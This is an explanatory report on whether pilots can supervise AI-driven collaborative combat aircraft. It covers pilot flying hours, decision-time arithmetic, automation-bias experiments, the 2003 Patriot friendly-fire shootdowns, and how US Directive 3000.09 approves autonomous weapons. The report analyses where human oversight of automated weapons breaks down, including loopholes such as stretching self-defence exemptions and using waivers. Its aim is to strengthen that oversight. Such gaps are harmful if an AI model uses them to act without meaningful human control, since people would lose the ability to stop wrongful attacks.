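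American fighter pilots already fly too little, for reasons unrelated to AI. John Venable of the Mitchell Institute, an air power research organisation, estimates that they now fly about once a month when not deployed, according to Military Times' *Air Force fighter pilots fall below sortie minimum* (2026). The Air Force has said in the past that they need nine or ten flights a month to be ready for combat. Venable based his estimate on conversations with commanders and pilots because the service stopped publishing the rate after 2023. He says that moving money away from 6,000 maintenance posts made the problem worse.

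The table shows how long a pilot flying at different rates would take to reach 2,000 hours. "Banger" had passed that total before he flew against Heron's software. The table assumes 1.4 hours a sortie, consistent with Venable's figures for Israeli pilots.

| Rate of flying | Sorties a month | Years to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli pilots, by Venable's account | 20 | 6 |
| Needed for combat readiness in the US Air Force | 9–10 | 12–13 |
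| US Air Force in fiscal 2023 | 5.5 | 22 |
| US Air Force now, by Venable's estimate | 1 | 119 |

No pilot's career would match the last row exactly, because pilots fly much more on deployment and also practise in simulators. But if Venable is even roughly right, the Air Force is producing few pilots with Banger's experience just as it needs them to assess mission software.

Training more beginners can make this worse for a time. New pilots need experienced ones to fly with, and the Air Force has trouble keeping its instructors, according to *Retaining U.S. Air Force Combat Aviation Experience* (2026), a dissertation from the RAND School of Public Policy. The dissertation tested special career paths for instructors in a computer model of fighter units and found that these would raise experience levels modestly but do little in the near term to help squadrons take in new pilots, given the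 number of fighters available. Buying CCAs instead of crewed jets would leave new pilots fewer aircraft in which to gain flying hours, because CCAs have no cockpit.

Simulators could replace some of the lost flying, but pilots who practise mainly against AI may learn its habits. If engineers then trained new software on those pilots' flying, or asked the pilots to rate it, the data and ratings would partly reflect what the pilots had learned from earlier software. Regular flights against other people would help guard against this.

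An air force could keep a small group of experts solely to test and judge software. At present such experts come from ordinary squadrons, where many pilots fly for years and only the best go on to the weapons school or to test flying. A much smaller force would have fewer candidates. It also could not recover quickly if it had cut too many pilots, because a pilot who finishes training in 2026 will not have 15 years' experience until 2041.

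## Whether a human can supervise aircraft that act within seconds

Even an expert pilot needs time to correct an aircraft's software. Suppose an F-22 pilot is leading four CCAs towards a group of enemy fighters at 300 metres a second. An enemy 60 kilometres away fires a missile at one of the CCAs, and the missile averages 1,000 metres a second. The gap closes at 1,300 metres a second, so the missile arrives in about 46 seconds. Meanwhile, each CCA sends the pilot two attacks to approve, and the pilot needs ten seconds to consider each one. All eight would take 80 seconds, and the pilot would still be considering the fifth when the missile arrived.

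These numbers are illustrative. Real missiles slow down once their motors burn out, and the CCA would probably turn away. If it fled at the same speed, the missile would need about 86 seconds to catch it, just long enough for the pilot to answer all eight requests, although the CCA would by then be flying away from its targets. The calculation also assumes the pilot does nothing else. A pilot flying a fighter, talking on the radio and watching for other missiles would have much less time for the CCAs.

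An air force could reduce the load in several ways. The table uses assumed times of 10 seconds for a single request and 15 for a whole group.

| Arrangement | Pilot's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each of eight attacks by four CCAs | 80 seconds | About half the answers come too late |
| Approve each attack, with only two CCAs | 40 seconds | Half as many aircraft |
| One request from each of four CCAs | 40 seconds | No say in each CCA's second attack |
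| One approval for the whole enemy group | 15 seconds | No separate look at each target |
| Veto: the CCAs attack unless the pilot objects | 80 seconds to check all eight | Attacks the pilot has not checked go ahead |

Group approval is the quickest method, but a pilot who spends 15 seconds on eight contacts gives each less than two seconds. That may be enough if the eight are flying in formation and one has just fired. It is probably too little to notice that one contact is slower than the rest and is following an airway.

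A veto removes the delay before firing but leaves the pilot with just as much to check. If the software announced all eight attacks together and waited ten seconds, the pilot could check one and the other seven would go ahead unchecked. A 40-second wait would allow four checks but use up most of the time the veto was supposed to save.

Checking contacts earlier helps more than any of these changes. Two formations flying towards each other, each at 300 metres a second, go from 150 kilometres apart to 60 in 150 seconds. A pilot who began at the longer distance could answer all eight requests with over a minute to spare. This works only if the sensors detect the enemy that early and keep track of each aircraft afterwards, which is hard against stealthy fighters or heavy jamming.

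### Directing several aircraft from a cockpit

Public trials have involved few aircraft per pilot. In the October 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A. In an earlier test in Florida, which the Air Force Research Laboratory announced in 2025, an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyrie drones. The F-15E has a second crew member who can manage drones while the pilot flies.

The Air Force's plans may require more. It has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), but past proposals range from three to eight for each crewed fighter. In the example above, eight CCAs making two requests each would need 160 seconds of the pilot's attention.

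Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. They divide the average time between one machine's requests for attention by the time each request takes. A CCA on patrol that needs ten seconds of attention every five minutes gives a fan-out of 30. In the missile example, each CCA needs ten seconds of attention every 23 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 2.3, or two whole aircraft. Even that is an overestimate, because people need time to remember what each aircraft was doing when they switch between them. The number of aircraft that pilots manage comfortably on patrol is therefore a poor guide to how many they could direct in a fight.

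In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's top acquisition office, told a conference on military training and simulation that the amount of information was already overwhelming operators. With CCAs, he said, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He compared the interface he wants to a mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He said decisions about where to point and what to shoot should be largely intuitive for the person in the fight.

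Trevithick reports that developers have so far concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. A tablet can reduce an order to a few taps, but the pilot has to look down at it, and a fighter flying at 300 metres a second travels three kilometres during a ten-second glance. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another. An overloaded pilot could then hand two CCAs to somebody in a radar aircraft, if the link worked and that person already understood the situation.

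Cropsey's remedy has a drawback for human control, because software decides what to leave out of the simpler display. If it replaces a contact's speed, height, radio signals and history with a red triangle, the pilot can decide faster but no longer sees details that might have been a reason to refuse. Designers could keep the triangle and flag anything that doesn't fit it, such as a supposed fighter flying at an airliner's speed, but the pilot would then depend on the software to detect when its own classification is doubtful.

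### Experiments on trust in a machine's advice

People often accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. They may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

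The participants had to decide whether pictures showed their own country's military aircraft or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

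Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the suggestions were right or wrong at random, they must have contradicted about half of the first answers, so participants accepted the advice in at most 46% of disagreements. They followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested program, but followed the program more often when both were still in testing.

A little knowledge of AI apparently made people more willing to rely on the machine. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when a program advised them, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most.

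However, these percentages include people who corrected an error. The participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. A fighter pilot would know the task far better but might also have seen the software be right hundreds of times.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the program corresponded more closely to how much it deserved. Training may be the reason, since all cadets learn about military technology and AI, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single course, and none of them was flying an aircraft during the test.

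Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. So improving the software may make the pilot less likely to catch wrong labels, even as it reduces their number.

In 2021, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tried to measure in flight how much pilots trusted an AI program. The University of Iowa flew pilots in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer while a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls as the program directed, so that the program appeared to be flying the aircraft. Sensors recorded the rear pilot's physical responses and where he was looking. A pilot who didn't trust the program would presumably keep looking up from his other tasks to check on the aircraft.

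DARPA's announcement described the method but gave no results. The method would measure only how much a pilot trusted the software, and a pilot who never looked up might be trusting a program that was about to make a mistake. To find out whether the trust was deserved, researchers would have to introduce errors and record how many the pilot noticed. A pilot who trusts software to fly may not trust it to identify targets. There is little research on people working with several AI aircraft at once, a subject Selmonaj and colleagues call "relatively unexplored" in defence.

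In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI that advises battle managers, who direct many aircraft from the ground or from a radar aircraft. In the first of these trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints, airmen and software developers spent two weeks in Las Vegas in April building prototypes (CSIAC, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*). In the second, that summer, the AI produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone, according to initial results reported in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025). At a third trial in September, operators again received many possible courses of action and carried out only some (U.S. Air Force, *Human machine teaming in battle management*).

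Those figures measure how much advice the software produced, not how well people judged it. If a human team came up with three plans, software that produced 30 times as many would give the commander 90, which would take 15 minutes to read at ten seconds each. Software could rank the plans and show only the top three, but the commander would then be relying on the ranking. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, told reporters in September 2025 that some of the AI's plans were not fully workable.

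### The loss of the Tornado

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure on people who think a missile is about to hit them. The US Army's Patriot crews faced that pressure in Iraq in 2003, when they had authority to fire a highly automated weapon. Patriot is a ground-based system of radars and launchers that can attack aircraft and missiles. The crews' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves.

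At 2:48 am on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains why the Patriot crew fired.

A symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They used the Identification Friend or Foe system (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, and the crew fired in what they took to be self-defence.

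The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted query, but its crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace, and the inquiry thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

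The crew's one check, an IFF query, was also weaker than it seemed. A reply would have saved the Tornado, but the lack of one did little to confirm that the target was a missile, because the Patriot's computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

The inquiry found that the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was too broad. Engineers had based it on many missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado descending to land matched it. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they couldn't have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

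FlightGlobal adds that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that their battery had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Their most recent experience had taught them that the system was right.

In its public findings, the American investigation blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF and found that the battery crew had followed the rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules but considered the rules themselves a contributory factor, along with the training, the missing communications and the plan for routing aircraft home past the batteries.

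### The loss of the F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before the next shot. They left batteries in automatic mode, in which Patriot attacks unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April.

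The Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing fire for the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker near the expected target and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

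US Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account, in which nobody meant to fire yet. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, one battery mistook White's jet for a missile and told the command centre, which marked it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The matching reports made everybody "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be fired.

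Neither account gives exactly how long the operators had, but in both they had little information that could have contradicted the radar picture. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, but they were passing reports to one another, so each additional report seemed to confirm the threat without adding much evidence. A track of White's flight from a radar aircraft or his carrier would have been more useful evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the American systems lacked the communication links and software to match tracks from different sensors reliably.

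An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said it would not discipline anyone.

A pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews. Between the two Patriot shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, according to FlightGlobal. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy one. The pilot had little time and a warning from one sensor.

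### Why the Patriot crews trusted the system

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, blames decisions made years earlier more than the crews. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews about it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units came to believe in "trusting the system without question". The Army also put inexperienced people in important positions and trained them with rote drills. An Army board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

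Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It found that the Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks and then used them among many friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

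That ratio can make even accurate software dangerous. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. CCAs would have the same problem wherever friendly or civilian aircraft greatly outnumber enemies. A pilot told that the software is 99.99% accurate would probably not expect so many of its warnings to be wrong.

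Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the invasion, asked Hawley how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks no training can keep people reliably alert for that long. He says people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation and are slow to take over when something goes wrong. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if somebody is sitting at the controls.

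Patriot also shows the risk of trusting automation too little. After White's death, the Air Force banned the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast to get that approval, so the ban in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles at targets the batteries were defending. Hawley still favours highly automated operation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

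### The conditions under which supervision works

The shootings and the experiments suggest that a supervisor needs enough time, information that the software has not already used, training that includes the software's mistakes, and authority to refuse. In-the-loop and on-the-loop designs both need all four, but they fail differently when one is missing.

If time runs out before the pilot decides, a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) with a human in the loop holds its fire, and the pilot may lose the chance to attack or the CCA itself. With a human on the loop, the CCA fires and might shoot down an airliner. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed their own lives were at stake, which made waiting very hard. A pilot can wait longer when only the CCA is in danger, but not when the enemy missile is heading for the pilot's own aircraft.

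Having enough time doesn't guarantee careful judgement, and a lack of it may not explain every failure. Kahn and colleagues think reports that Israeli operators spent only seconds on each Lavender target were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, giving each operator another minute would not have changed much.

Independent information can help a pilot catch errors more than extra seconds can. Suppose software mislabels one contact in 100, and a pilot with separate evidence notices nine out of ten of those errors. Only one contact in 1,000 would then keep a wrong label. If the pilot sees only the software's track and label, the pilot will tend to be wrong in the same cases, and the error rate may stay close to one in 100. A CCA's pilot could get separate evidence from the fighter's own radar, a radar aircraft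 or civilian air traffic data. Networks that merge all sensors into one picture make it harder to check a label independently, because the pilot can't tell whether three sources support it or one source has been copied three times.

Both designs need that evidence, but a human on the loop must find and act on it before the weapon fires. A veto is most useful when the pilot already has a reason to object, such as a controller's recent report of a friendly flight in the area. It protects much less against an error that nobody expects. Being able to call off a missile in flight would give a pilot more time. Patriot operators have this ability, but the officer who made the launchers ready did not use it in time to save White.

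Training has to include cases in which the software is wrong. After 2003 the Army added such cases for Patriot crews and taught them to question the system's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much, and that crews in tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among experts such as pilots. It recommends consistent designs so that a control doesn't change its meaning between versions. Consistency matters because an officer can misunderstand what an order will do. When the Patriot launchers were on standby, the order to make them ready was the last human decision before firing, but the officer who gave it thought another would follow.

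Pilots must be able to refuse an attack in practice as well as under the rules. A Patriot crew was free not to fire, but its training favoured firing early. If a squadron questions every pilot who lets a CCA be shot down and never questions one who approved a doubtful attack, its pilots will learn to approve. In-the-loop designs are particularly prone to this because the pilot can come to treat approval as routine. Refusing is even harder in on-the-loop designs, because the pilot has to interrupt an attack the software has already begun.

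Supervision is most likely to work when a pilot leads a few collaborative combat aircraft, starts identifying contacts early and approves the first long-range shots. The evidence that a pilot can usefully veto the actions of several aircraft at close range is weak. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* recommends keeping a human in the loop during tests, training and early service, possibly followed by a cautious period with a human on the loop. To decide when to make that change, an air force would need to know how often pilots catch the software's errors.

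An air force could secretly insert wrong labels into exercises and count how many the pilots reject when they lead one, two, four or eight CCAs. The errors would have to be rare, or pilots would become unusually suspicious. If one label in 100 were wrong and a pilot handled eight requests a flight, the pilot would meet a wrong label about once every 12 or 13 flights. At 5.5 sorties a month, the US Air Force's rate for fighter pilots in fiscal 2023, that is about five a year at most. Much of the testing would therefore probably have to take place in simulators.

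## How militaries approve autonomous weapons and assign responsibility for them

If an air force measured how often pilots catch wrong labels, someone would still have to decide whether the results were good enough. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 gives that decision to a few of the Pentagon's most senior officials, but only for some weapons. An uncrewed fighter might need their approval twice or not at all, depending on what its software can attack and who has to order the attack.

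### The two approvals

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest-ranking US military officer. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve the weapon again before it enters service, as must the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing.

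Formal development starts after a preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at a set milestone. Laboratory work and field experiments come earlier and need no senior approval. In early 2023 Breaking Defense described the CCA as still experimental, but jets with production contracts are past that stage. "Fielding" means putting a weapon, even a prototype, into operational use. Sending the YFQ-44A on an armed patrol in wartime would count as fielding, but its missile test in July 2026 did not.

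The table gives the main points that the officials must verify each time.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it in practice |
| Limits | The weapon keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Commanders and operators have training in what the weapon can and cannot do |
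| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have assessed reliability under those conditions |
| Later faults | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure | Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and somebody monitors it for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

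The directive gives no figures for any of this. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is not the same as reducing them as far as possible. The under secretary for research is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for reliability.

If officials set the threshold at one misidentified aircraft in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 correct identifications in a row to be 95% confident that the software met it. If the supplier then replaced the neural network that identifies aircraft, testers would have to start again or assume that the new network was at least as good as the old one.

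The monitoring requirement may also be hard to meet. Officials on three of the ten AI projects in the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 survey did not know whether anyone would do such monitoring. A weapon whose managers still did not know this just before fielding should fail its senior review, though the survey doesn't show that any weapon has failed one.

### An uncrewed fighter under review

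The Pentagon's definition of a specific target group largely determines whether the FQ-44 needs the senior review. "A particular flight of enemy aircraft" counts as such a group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft does not. An F-22 pilot who tells the FQ-44 to attack two contacts on the display has selected a group. A commander who orders it to clear an area of a certain model of fighter has named only a type, and the software will select the aircraft. A useful test is whether the order covers aircraft that nobody has yet detected.

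| Order to the FQ-44 | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Attack these two aircraft, with the pilot approving each shot | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Attack this flight of enemy fighters | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
| Attack any fighter of this type in this area while the pilot watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | Required twice |
| Clear this area with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Required twice |
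| Fire at aircraft that attack you, unless the pilot objects | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt as defence |
| Jam any enemy radar you detect | Autonomous, without lethal or physical force | Exempt |

The jet qualifies for the exemption in the top two rows only if its designers do not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode, such as one for clearing an area.

The word "intend" leaves some room for argument. Software that can find a flight again after it scatters can probably also find other aircraft of the same type. If the designers lock that function and describe the jet as semi-autonomous, the exemption seems to apply, because it depends on the modes they intend rather than everything the software could do.

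The Air Force says its CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons", which would place the jets in the exempt category. Under Pentagon purchasing rules, a programme is supposed to document that judgement before formal development and again before fielding. The service is responsible for submitting a weapon for senior review, although it can ask a standing working group of officials whether a review is necessary. A doubtful case might therefore never reach senior officials if nobody in the programme recognised it as doubtful.

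The review also covers only weapons, and much of the AI used in an attack may be outside the weapon. Software that advises a battle manager on which aircraft to attack would probably need no senior review, because the directive excludes anything that is not a weapon system. This would be true even if the battle manager accepted nearly all the software's advice. Just Security expects individual weapons to become parts of larger networks, and wants the Pentagon to clarify how its categories apply to AI that plans attacks. Early in the Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military site, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A more careful review of the weapon would not have prevented that mistake.

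### Attacks in self-defence

Two exemptions for defensive weapons could apply to uncrewed fighters. Both require that an operator supervise the weapon and that the targets be materiel (equipment, not people).

One covers the defence of bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. It was written with systems such as Patriot in mind, but it includes "networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel", so an FQ-44 that shot down missiles aimed at its pilot's F-22 could probably qualify. The other, which the Pentagon added in 2023, covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles, even when the attack isn't especially fast or large.

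Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that in this second exemption "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", because almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He gave the example of an armed robot dog that wandered near enemy tanks, and pointed out that tanks usually have people inside them.

The problem is greater for a fighter. An enemy jet 60 kilometres away flying towards the FQ-44 is both a threat to it and what its commander sent it to destroy. A mode that let the FQ-44 fire first at any such aircraft would work much like a mode for clearing an area, but the Air Force could describe it as self-defence. The Pentagon could prevent this by limiting the exemption to missiles already in flight and aircraft that have fired.

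Jamming makes the exemption even less certain, because the FQ-44's pilot cannot stop an attack once the link fails. Breaking Defense interprets the exemption for networked defence as permitting a weapon to fire even after the link is lost. That could save a crew under missile attack, but nobody could catch a false track like the one that led to Lieutenant White's death in 2003.

### Updates and waivers

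An approved autonomous weapon needs two new approvals, one for development and one to enter service, if its software, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The same rule applies to a semi-autonomous weapon that gains an autonomous mode. If the Air Force first bought the FQ-44 to attack selected flights and later wanted it to clear areas by itself, the Air Force would need both approvals for the new mode.

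Whether a change is substantial will be a frequent question for jets whose mission software the Air Force can replace. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of code in ten months of flying. Replacing one company's mission software with another's would presumably be a substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon, while fixing a display fault would not. A new version of the software that identifies aircraft could have large effects even if little of the code changed.

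After a weapon's first full operational tests, engineers must still check that each update, however small, has not damaged critical safety features, using automated tools where they can. The Pentagon's independent test office sets the standards for these checks. The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress agreed to the cut, fewer people would be available to test software that changes more often.

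Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defence, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, for a waiver in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set a time limit on waivers. An air force losing fighters every day could easily make a case for one.

A waiver removes the senior review, but the weapon must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and its service must still test it and obtain a legal review. Nobody outside the service would have to confirm that it had met these requirements.

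### What commanders and operators must do

Once a weapon is in service, its users take on the main duties. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a specialist field, must use it in line with how it was designed, tested and approved. They may not modify or use it in a way that needs senior approval it does not have. A commander with FQ-44s that qualified as semi-autonomous could order them to attack a particular flight but not to clear an area, even if a technician could switch that function on.

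Everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to do so. A pilot can therefore share responsibility with others. Officials answer for approving the weapon, the service for testing it and training its operators, the commander for the mission, and the pilot for the orders given to the jet.

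A Pentagon official told NOTUS that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The same official said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". However, the directive does not require a human in the loop, and it includes a process for approving weapons that attack without further human intervention.

### What is known about past reviews

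The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, adding the working group, a flowchart and the department's ethical principles for AI. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the experiments on automation bias, was directing the Pentagon office in charge of the policy at the time. He said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Mary Wareham, who helped found the campaign against such weapons, agreed and objected to the policy for that reason. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new version would make development easier, because programme managers would now know exactly what they had to do.

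Outsiders know little about how the process has worked. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or that the Pentagon had granted waivers.

Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* quotes a senior official as saying in August 2023 that the Pentagon had started the review process, but that he could say little because the details were classified. It is therefore unclear whether the CCA has had a senior review or whether the Air Force has judged it exempt. Just Security reads the policy as meaning that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but found no direct official statement to that effect.

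Congress gets more information than the public. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and another passed in 2024 requires regular reports to them on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Secrecy is partly justified because an enemy could exploit knowledge of what an aircraft may attack by itself. But the Pentagon could publish the annual number of reviews, approvals and waivers without naming any weapon.

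### The order to revise the directive

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum says the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the aims include faster adoption of AI and clear lines of accountability. The memorandum also cancels the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

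The deadline fell in early September. By early December no revised text appeared to be public, so the 2023 version is probably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would act before considering the consequences, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for details of the revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy would be out of date within six months and that the Pentagon also had to consider what adversaries were doing. Horowitz was less concerned about the revision because he expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Just Security argues for a limited update that would clarify how tightly an order must define a target group. That clarification could determine whether the FQ-44 may keep pursuing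 a flight of aircraft that has scattered without being classed as an autonomous weapon that needs senior review.

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over issues including the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security cites the dispute as an example of the directive's definitions entering public debate.

### Proposals in Congress

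A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for a defence bill that would put the review process into law, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would keep the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

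The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require these weapons to:

- allow a human operator to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that permits manual control;
- supply enough data for the operator to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The records would be the most useful addition for uncrewed fighters, because if an FQ-44 shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators could see what its sensors had detected and why the software had classified the contact as an enemy. The bill would also set up a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, such as the software labelling an airliner as a bomber before a pilot corrects it. Near-miss reports could show how often people catch the software's mistakes, which the public trials have not measured.

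The requirements for supervision would be harder to apply. A weapon can "allow" supervision without anyone watching it, and a jet that has lost its link cannot receive an order to stop. If Congress meant that supervision must be possible throughout a mission, the FQ-44 would have to stop attacking once the enemy jammed its link, but it could continue if the requirement applied only to its design. NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what appropriate human judgment would be.

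The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists a study, with a senior official in charge, of how AI affects the skills that service members need in war. That study could provide better evidence on whether pilots are losing the expertise they need to judge software.

As far as public reports show, Congress had not passed a final defence bill by early December. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version because of the Iran war. The House also voted to attach its bill to voting legislation that had stalled in the Senate. The House version has its own provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New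 Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, so the two chambers would have to agree on a common text.

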